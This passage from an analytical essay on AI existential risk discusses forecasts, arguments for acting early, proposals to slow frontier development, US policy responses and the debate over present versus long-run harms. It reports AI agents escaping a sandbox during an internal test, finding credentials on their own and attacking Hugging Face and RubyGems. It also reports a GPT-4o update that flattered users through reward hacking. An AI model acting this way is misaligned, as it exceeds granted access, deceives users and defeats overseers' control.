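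A single probability also doesn't show how the catastrophe would happen. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast would not have prepared the company for laptops. Two people might both put the risk at 10%, one because she fears a sudden takeover and the other because he expects a gradual handover of power. Better tests of individual models might reduce the first risk but do almost nothing about the second.

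### Who gives the estimates

People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, attend talks about them and answer surveys. Before a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk, the median audience member put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The questions were worded slightly differently and asked two years apart, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

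The same effect operates among professionals. Carlsmith wrote that he and the people he discussed these issues with most were heavily selected for concern, and that he found this hard to correct for. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community, and they think forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. But superforecasters gave some of the lowest estimates in the 2022 tournament, so any such effect was too weak to alarm them.

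*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely than skeptics to learn them. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test the first by teaching the material to experts chosen at random and asking for their estimates before and after.

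Money and reputation also influence what people say. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people a warning of doom might be partly a marketing strategy. Saying that a company's product might destroy the world implies that the product is very powerful, and safety organisations find it easier to raise money when people are afraid. But companies also have reasons to reassure customers, investors and regulators, and many of their employees own shares. Coxon claimed that executives choose words that "sound sensible" to the press while people at the companies express fear in private. If he is right, the industry's public statements understate what its staff believe.

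These incentives push in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is stronger. An independent, anonymous survey of all staff at the frontier developers would help, especially because AI Impacts' sample under-represents them. It would remove some of the pressure to sound alarmed or calm, but it wouldn't correct for who chose to work there.

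## The case for acting before such systems exist

Two people who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree about when to act on it. One may want to start now, while the other prefers to wait until researchers know what a superintelligence would look like. People who want to start now rely on four arguments:

1. Safeguards take years to develop.
2. Nobody could undo the harm.
3. There may be no warning sign that everyone accepts.
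4. A small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a moderate cost that is certain.

Writers often run these together, although an objection to one may leave the others untouched.

### Why lead time matters

Stuart Russell illustrates the need for an early start with a story about aliens, which Yudkowsky (2017) retells in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. If people received radio signals from space, spotted a spaceship and learned that aliens would land in thirty years, they would start thinking about the landing that day. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who thinks that is too early should have a schedule showing what to do and how long before the landing to do it, and that someone without a schedule is probably just procrastinating.

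The alien story differs from the case of AI in two ways. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so we could have much less than thirty years to prepare. And the aliens are coming whatever we do, whereas people are building AI and could choose to build it later or not at all.

Making laws takes time, as research does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI progress. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

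A simple calculation shows what a delay costs. Suppose that superintelligence, for as long as it has not arrived, is equally likely to arrive at any moment. If the median arrival time is m years away, the chance that it arrives within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/m)

Suppose also that safeguards take 10 years to develop. They will be ready in 10 years if work starts now, and in 15 if it starts in five years. These are the chances that AI arrives first:

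| Median time until AI arrives | Work starts now | Work starts in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 13% | 19% |
| 15 years | 37% | 50% |
| 4 years | 82% | 93% |

The delay does the most damage when the median is eight or nine years away, adding about 15 percentage points to the chance that the plan fails. It adds little with a median of 50 years, because there is probably plenty of time. It also adds less with a median of 4 years than with a median of 15 years, but only because the plan will probably fail anyway.

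This is why some people who expect superintelligence soon now favor slowing AI development. The result depends only on the ratio of t to m, so doubling the time until AI arrives helps as much as halving the time that safeguards take. Either would lower the 82% to 58%. Delaying every possible arrival date by two years would lower it only to 75%.

The 10-year figure is an assumption, because nobody knows how long it will take to find safeguards. Even if AI arrives before them, it might not cause a catastrophe, because it could be harmless or people could contain it.

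### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments usually regulate a technology after it has done some damage. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too fast. This approach worked because the markets opened again the next day. It would not work for a permanent loss of control over AI, because people could no longer enforce new rules.

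The permanence of a loss is separate from its size. Few people would give up much to prevent the extinction of a beetle, which is permanent, while a world war is a far greater loss that survivors can still learn from. Permanence makes losing control of AI for good a worse mistake than restricting it unnecessarily, because people can later lift a restriction but cannot regain the control. In practice, restrictions can also be hard to lift, especially if some companies profit from them. A government that knows which mistake is worse must still decide how much to give up to avoid it.

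### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argues that people who want to wait because they expect to see the danger coming won't agree on what they see. He cites a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

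In his view, the students hesitated because they feared looking foolish, not because they doubted there was a fire. A fire alarm removes that fear, since everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He thinks no event short of artificial general intelligence itself will do the same for AI, because experts will always be able to explain away an impressive result. When a computer beat the world chess champion, for example, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought.

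Even insiders can be wrong shortly before a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the forecasts failed, and he accepts that other people who said "fifty years" were right. He argues that the forecasters could not tell which group they were in. A commenter on his essay compares this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The player always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one, and the lead-time calculation makes the same assumption.

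The attack on Hugging Face partly tested Yudkowsky's argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and was a little surprised that more people had not reacted as he did, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). The muted reaction he described fits the smoke-filled room experiment rather well. But incidents and warnings have also moved people to act together. When more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a letter about the pace of AI that July, John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, wrote that he had signed because it helps to "establish common knowledge". Yudkowsky says a fire alarm creates common knowledge, so his claim that there will never be one looks too strong.

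Another commenter pointed out that people respond to alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments could likewise agree in advance on a threshold, such as AI completing a month-long research project unaided, and on how to respond when a system reaches it. That threshold would serve as an alarm, but someone would still have to choose it before people agreed about the danger.

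As Yudkowsky acknowledges, the lack of an alarm does not show that the danger is close. There was no alarm in 1950 either. His argument supports an early start only if there is a real chance that AI will arrive before people could finish the safeguards.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

People insure their houses even though most houses never burn down, and the same reasoning applies to extinction. Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of human extinction from 2% to 1.9%. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 8 million lives on average. A government willing to spend $1 million to save one life should be willing to spend up to $8 trillion on this precaution. It is hard, however, to find out whether a precaution would lower the risk by that much.

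WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* quotes Russell making a stronger claim, comparing the race to superintelligence to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of death is about 17%, which is high enough to refuse the game without a theory about small probabilities.

Taken too far, this kind of reasoning lets tiny probabilities dominate decisions, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives in return. If you give him even a one-in-a-billion chance of telling the truth, handing over the wallet saves a thousand lives on average, so it seems you should do it. Almost everyone thinks this reasoning has gone wrong somewhere.

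The usual reply is that the case for acting on AI doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities. Aaron Scher of MIRI cited the 10% median from AI Impacts' survey when he made the case on TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State. Even LeCun's figure of under 0.01% would allow for up to 800,000 expected deaths among people alive today. The objection does succeed against anyone who counts trillions of future people to justify drastic measures at odds of one in a billion. At those odds nobody can tell whether a precaution would lower the risk or raise it, so multiplying the numbers gives no guidance.

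### Whether it is too early

In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng's attitude made some sense for somebody who thought AI was very distant, since with a median of 50 years a five-year delay adds only 6 percentage points. It makes much less sense now that several companies are spending heavily to build superintelligence and many forecasters expect human-level AI within a decade or two.

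A more specific worry is that early rules will fit the wrong technology. Rules written in 2016, when the most famous AI system played Go, might not have covered chatbots or agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that proposals in 2023 to pause AI made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. He says models at the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong.

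If he is right, early work is worth less than the calculation assumes. Suppose work in the first five years achieves only half as much as later work. Starting now would then finish the safeguards in 12.5 years instead of 10. With a median arrival time of 15 years, the chance that AI arrives first would be 44%, compared with 50% if people waited. An early start would still help, but only about half as much.

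Some safeguards also depend little on how the technology works. Governments can train inspectors, require companies to report incidents, and negotiate ways to verify an agreement before they know what the most dangerous system will look like. Detailed technical standards are the rules most likely to go out of date.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, but over decades, because after researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and people and organisations have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

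Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but didn't help predict new cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, so people will have time to adapt.

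"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, concludes that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about the risks and to build resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose likely harms include greater inequality.

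Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence about adoption, but it mostly concerns customers. A hospital's caution does not slow a developer that uses AI in its own research. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came during an internal test. They also describe their picture as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so it is compatible with a substantial chance of something much worse.

A government that doesn't know who is right can begin with measures that help in either case, such as more secure software, independent audits and incident reporting. A ban on superintelligence is a harder choice, because it could prevent the worst outcome if Yudkowsky is right but would do needless damage if Narayanan and Kapoor are. Resilience helps more with a cyberattack or a financial crash than with a takeover, from which people would have no chance to recover.

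### The cost of delay

Slowing AI could also cause deaths by delaying cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would immediately end all death, delaying it by a year would save lives overall only if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.075 points. A one-year delay that lowered the risk from 10% to 8% would save lives overall in both cases.

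Bostrom has reached different conclusions about timing depending on whose lives he counted. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In a 2026 paper on the best time to develop superintelligence, he considered only people alive today, who will otherwise die of old age or disease. He compared developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition and found that even a high risk of catastrophe could be worth accepting. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about a slowdown because they have different views of what we owe to future generations.

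### Whether safety work could backfire

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, assume that AI is an existential threat and argue that safety measures may increase the threat. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail disastrously, measures that postpone the failure give AI time to become more powerful before it happens.

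Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies. An optimist denies that the fall is certain. Others accept that it is, but try to limit the damage by putting a net under the climber, or expect the benefits and lessons of a longer climb to outweigh a worse fall. Cappelen and colleagues argue against the optimist that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment. It also requires more and more precision as the stakes rise, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without any precision.

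Their argument relies heavily on failure being certain, which would follow if people kept making AI more powerful forever and always ran some risk. If they stopped, failure might never happen. The argument therefore doesn't count against a slowdown or a ban, which would keep AI from becoming more powerful. It is a bigger concern for developers who fix the visible faults in a model and then feel safe enough to build a stronger one.

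### Calls to slow or stop

The most far-reaching of the recent demands is a ban on superintelligence, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organised the letter. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the first signatories, and by July 2026 more than 71,000 people had signed. The statement does not specify who would decide when scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, or how to enforce the ban.

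*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that Schulman signed, asks for less. Its 1,171 signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI research. The letter asks for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, because no company or country wants to slow down alone while its rivals carry on.

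In September, Amodei proposed a slowdown in three steps. Each frontier developer would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with legal help from their governments. Those governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If safeguards took ten years to develop, two extra years would make only a modest difference, so he must expect research on current models to produce them much sooner.

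In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

His most concrete proposal is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, as Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports. This would put a minimum on the generation time in Ord's analysis. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year. If each doubled AI's capability, the yearly gain would still be sixteenfold, compared with about four thousandfold for monthly generations. Developers might avoid the wait by making many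 improvements, each too small to count as significant.

Critics doubt that Amodei should be the one to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objects to letting the industry police itself. LeCun thinks centralised control of AI is more dangerous than a takeover by AI, and other sceptics cited by TVW fear rules that favour the largest companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, supports most of the proposals in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thinks they don't go far enough. He argues that companies could write risk reports that satisfied the law without revealing much, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it.

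### How governments have responded

The American government can block the release of an AI model. Earlier in 2026 it cited national security to block new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders, ARY News reports. Since then it has relied mainly on voluntary measures. Trump has signed orders to limit regulation by the states, and a voluntary partnership lets intelligence agencies examine developers' frontier models before release. In September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal and external auditors.

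Neither of the two leading AI powers welcomed a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The two countries have nevertheless agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but would not slow AI development.

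Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on AI guardrails in mid-September. A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). House Republicans hope to pass a milder bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that the bill would set up a centre to develop and test safety rules, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

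Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party has not even decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and that states may act sooner than Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, so Democrats would have to win over up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

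## How the long-run risk relates to the present harms of generative AI

Legislators who debate superintelligence also have to deal with the harm AI already does. Some critics say the debate hinders efforts to address that harm. Others think the two problems share some causes, so a few well-chosen rules would help with both.

### Present-day harms

Fraud is the easiest harm to measure, because victims know what they lost. In January 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The employee stopped suspecting one after a video call with deepfakes, computer-generated imitations of real people, of the firm's finance chief and several colleagues, and sent the fraudsters about $25 million.

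False information can reach even people who pay for expert advice. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government on the welfare system, after an academic noticed that the report cited nonexistent papers and quoted words that a judge never wrote. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model.

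Chatbots can also harm vulnerable users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility, but the week they sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Discrimination is harder to prove, because rejected job applicants rarely learn how software ranked them. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after more than a hundred employers that used its screening tools turned him down. In May 2025 a federal judge let him pursue the age-discrimination part of the case on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. Experiments on language models give clearer evidence. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University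 of Washington gave three models hundreds of real résumés with different names attached, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests.

The Arup fraud was misuse. The software did what the fraudsters wanted, and software that followed their wishes more closely would only have helped them. In the other three cases, a system allegedly did something its designers had not intended, which is a small-scale example of premise 2.

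### Three claims that critics often combine

Critics of the debate about extinction often make three claims together:

1. The long-run risk is unreal.
2. Talk about it takes attention from present harms.
3. Companies promote it for gain.

The long-run risk could be real even if warnings about it draw attention from present harms or benefit AI companies. One real danger can draw attention from another, as a war can from an epidemic, and a company can profit from a true warning, as smoke detector manufacturers do from warnings about fire. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher drew a similar distinction in *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023), between evaluating a particular risk and the politics of risk.

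People also accept some of the claims without the others. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) thinks apocalyptic talk is a distraction, but in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* he grants that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say. Gary Marcus wrote that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but called Coxon's account of the thinking inside OpenAI and Anthropic "disconcerting (and plausible)" (quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*).

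The first claim depends on the arguments about capability, goals and control. The other two claims cannot settle it, because a warning can be distracting and profitable whether or not it is true.

### The distraction charge

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks warnings of doom help companies avoid responsibility for products that work badly. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market their systems as "superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She says they are lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls the result "regulatory capture", where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

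In November, Timnit Gebru told the journalist Gil Duran that she takes the warnings to mean AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anybody else does (Duran, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*). She also recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

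Alex Hanna, director of research at Gebru's institute, and the linguist Emily Bender are more concerned with the evidence that reaches policymakers. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they argue that people who fear extinction cite company research that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI, for example, claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems not found in its training data, but would not let anyone see the data. Hanna and Bender want regulators to rely instead on peer-reviewed studies of harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software.

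In an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, says some existential arguments imply that we must wait until "the people who are most privileged now" are in danger before a risk is big enough to matter. This is a fair criticism of anyone who became interested in AI's harms only on hearing that they might reach everybody. But it is not a reason to dismiss the risk of extinction, which would kill low-wage workers too.

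Ball adds that the warnings shift blame. Like Newport, he blames OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face, and objects to news reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". But people can hold OpenAI responsible and still describe its agents as pursuing goals. The owner of a dangerous dog is liable for letting it loose because the dog acts on its own.

A 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, gave two further reasons. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the editorial, relies on the argument that even a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention. That argument does not address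 the complaint about who dominates the discussion.

The management scholar Mohamed El Louadi makes a more systematic version of this argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He sorts risks into observable ones, such as job losses and the concentration of power, and speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. He argues that confusing the two sends money to problems nobody can yet solve, protects the largest companies from antitrust and privacy law, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

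His line between observable harms and speculative risks is less clear than it looks. One of the observable harms, that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", is a forecast. He listed misalignment and self-improving AI among the speculative risks and said neither had ever been observed. But he was writing in November 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face and before Anthropic reported that AI was doing a quarter of the company's research with only high-level supervision. Both events make it harder to treat the long-run risk as unconnected to anything observable, though neither involved a superintelligence.

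### A test of the charge

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits.

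Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made them more concerned about it, but not less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that worrying about one makes people worry less about the other.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, says the result shows that the charge "simply is not true". That goes too far. A participant can call both bias and extinction very worrying, but a legislature's time and a foundation's budget are limited. If a committee has time for ten hearings on AI and spends four on extinction, six remain for everything else. But if alarm about extinction persuades the committee to hold fifteen hearings, with four on extinction, eleven remain. Hoes and Gilardi did not study which of these happens, or how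 years of headlines affect press coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Researchers could test the rest of the charge by counting hearings, bills, grants and news articles about fraud or discrimination before and after a surge of interest in extinction, such as the one that followed Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Critics now lack evidence for this part of the charge. They would have it if work on present harms fell after the surge, or grew more slowly than in countries where the resignation got little coverage.

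Industry lobbying may be another reason present harms are neglected in the United States. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, but legislators later removed its ban on algorithmic discrimination, its duty of care and its requirement for impact assessments. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to gut the law. The same month, the White House urged Congress to override state laws on AI, create no new regulator and shield developers from liability. If lobbying is the main obstacle to regulation, people worried about discrimination have the same opponents as people worried about extinction.

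Those who fear extinction may also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and argue that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action. Their explanations include that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find exponential growth hard to imagine. The study came out ten months before Coxon's widely read post, so its conclusion about extinction warnings may be out of date, though wide readership need not lead to lasting action.

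### Who gains from the warnings

Bender voiced the suspicion about motives in a BBC interview quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She said the companies are telling people to "look over here" and never mind the environmental destruction and exploitation of workers. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour, like Véliz, sees the warnings as marketing, which he thinks is meant to attract investment. The technology critic Paris Marx also urges caution about the industry's warnings in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*.

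Marcus is suspicious of the money on both sides. He has suggested that executives who call human-level AI imminent may want to "drive up the valuations of their companies", as Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI* reports. He also says the people warning of doom have raised perhaps a billion dollars, according to Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), and doubts they have thought through the consequences of their actions. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he says the constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real problems worse.

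Warnings about AI have helped to create AI companies. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave the danger of AI as a reason for starting a company that would develop it more safely, and investors have since made both companies extremely valuable. The warnings could have had this effect even if every founder was sincere.

The usual reply is that some employees have risked a great deal of money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it would not take back such shares, but he could not have known that when he refused. Marketing can't easily explain his decision, so the reply counts against the claim that the warnings are lies. It doesn't show that companies gain nothing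 from them, because a sincere warning from someone who risked his own money may still impress investors.

The claim about motives is hard to test when every outcome supports it. Gebru told Duran that companies stepped up the rhetoric because they were about to sell shares to the public, and that they now use it as an excuse not to sell them. A better test is what companies ask governments to do. Her charge that Amodei wants self-regulation has fit less well since November, when he called for a law requiring audits and limits on recursive self-improvement. But rules that only a rich company can afford to follow might protect Anthropic from smaller rivals. Critics could check whether a company supports the parts of a law that would cost it most, such as liability, and not only the parts its competitors would struggle with.

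### Mediocre AI with wide access

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in March 2023, Marcus proposed a way to take both kinds of risk seriously. He distinguished between the risk from superintelligent machines beyond our control and the risk from "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely used and connected to other systems. He did not expect superintelligence soon and thought language models were a detour on the way to it, but he was already worried about mediocre AI.

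Marcus argued mainly that harm depends more on power than on intelligence, and that power often comes from access. A fool with the codes to a nuclear arsenal, for example, could destroy the world. Marcus worried about Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. He also cited a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that criminals could use ChatGPT to write convincing fraudulent messages in large numbers and to imitate the style of particular people.

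Giving an AI model more access can increase the harm it does, even if the model becomes no more intelligent and no less reliable. Suppose an AI agent does something harmful once in every 10,000 actions. If it takes 100 actions a day, it does harm about once every three months. If a company runs enough copies to take 10 million actions a day, they do harm a thousand times a day.

Restricting access is therefore a good remedy for mediocre AI, but it stops working if a system can obtain access by itself. OpenAI's mistakes gave the Hugging Face agents a way out of their sandbox, but the agents found the credentials for Hugging Face themselves. The more capable a system is, the less its access depends on what people meant to give it, so the two risks Marcus distinguished become harder to separate as models improve.

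He also called present models a "dress rehearsal" for future ones that might be even harder to control. He meant that people should use the problems of today's systems to work out what they will do about tomorrow's. When a Google researcher asked him to rank AI among the world's other dangers, he answered that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but that is no reason to stop working on sepsis. He thought that criticising people for worrying about the "wrong risks" helps nobody.

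### Shared causes

The most direct link between present harms and the long-run risk is that developers cannot guarantee how their models will behave. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with bad ideas. The company traced the problem partly to a training change that gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate answers that please them more highly, so the model learned to give such answers. This was reward hacking in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, some of them in distress.

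Competition pushes companies to release products they don't yet understand. A company that spends six more months testing how its chatbot treats suicidal users may lose customers to a rival. The same pressure discourages testing whether an agent stays within its limits.

Both the present harms and the long-run risk are worse when a few companies hold most of the power and outsiders cannot check what they do. Whittaker complains that a handful of corporations have centralised important functions with "almost no accountability". People who fear gradual disempowerment worry that the same concentration will leave citizens unable to resist. OpenAI has twice decided what outsiders could learn about its conduct. Hanna and Bender could not examine GPT-4's training data, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could look only at the questions and dates that OpenAI had agreed to.

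Present harms might cause part of the long-run risk, as in the accumulative route that Kasirzadeh describes. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay critical of the extinction argument, claims that work on surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI can also reduce longer-term existential risks. This is plausible where the danger comes from weakened institutions, but much less so where it comes from a single system that people cannot correct, because a country with honest newspapers and fair hiring could still build such a system.

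### Where the remedies meet and part

Independent audits would help with both problems. An auditor looking for racial bias and one looking for signs of sabotage each need access to the model, records of its training and freedom to publish the results. They need different tests, though, so a model that passes one audit may still fail the other.

A duty to report incidents would also help with both the long-run risk and the present harms. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* says that OpenAI's models broke into RubyGems, an online service for programmers, months before they attacked Hugging Face, but that the break-in was reported only in September. If it had been reported promptly, Hugging Face and others might have known to prepare. The same system could collect reports of chatbots that encourage self-harm. Without it, companies see these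 cases one complaint at a time and don't have to disclose them.

Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, says the government does not need to wait for new laws. She points out that officials can already charge companies and their executives for releasing dangerous or defective products, and warns against letting the debate about new rules "distract" from this. Hers is the most practical version of the distraction argument, because prosecutors could act on it at once. It applies to the attacks on RubyGems and Hugging Face as much as to ordinary consumer harm.

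Liability works less well as the possible damage grows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the expected cost to its owners is $10 billion. Liability gives them a tenth of the incentive they should have to avoid the risk. It gives them no incentive to avoid human extinction, because nobody would be alive to bring a claim.

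Other remedies help with only one of the problems. Rules on content, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes or a requirement to label generated video, protect people now but would not stop an AI system from escaping during an internal test. Limits on training the most capable models might delay superintelligence, but fraudsters can deceive a finance department with the models they already have. Bans on discriminatory hiring software and limits on recursive self-improvement also require inspectors with different skills.

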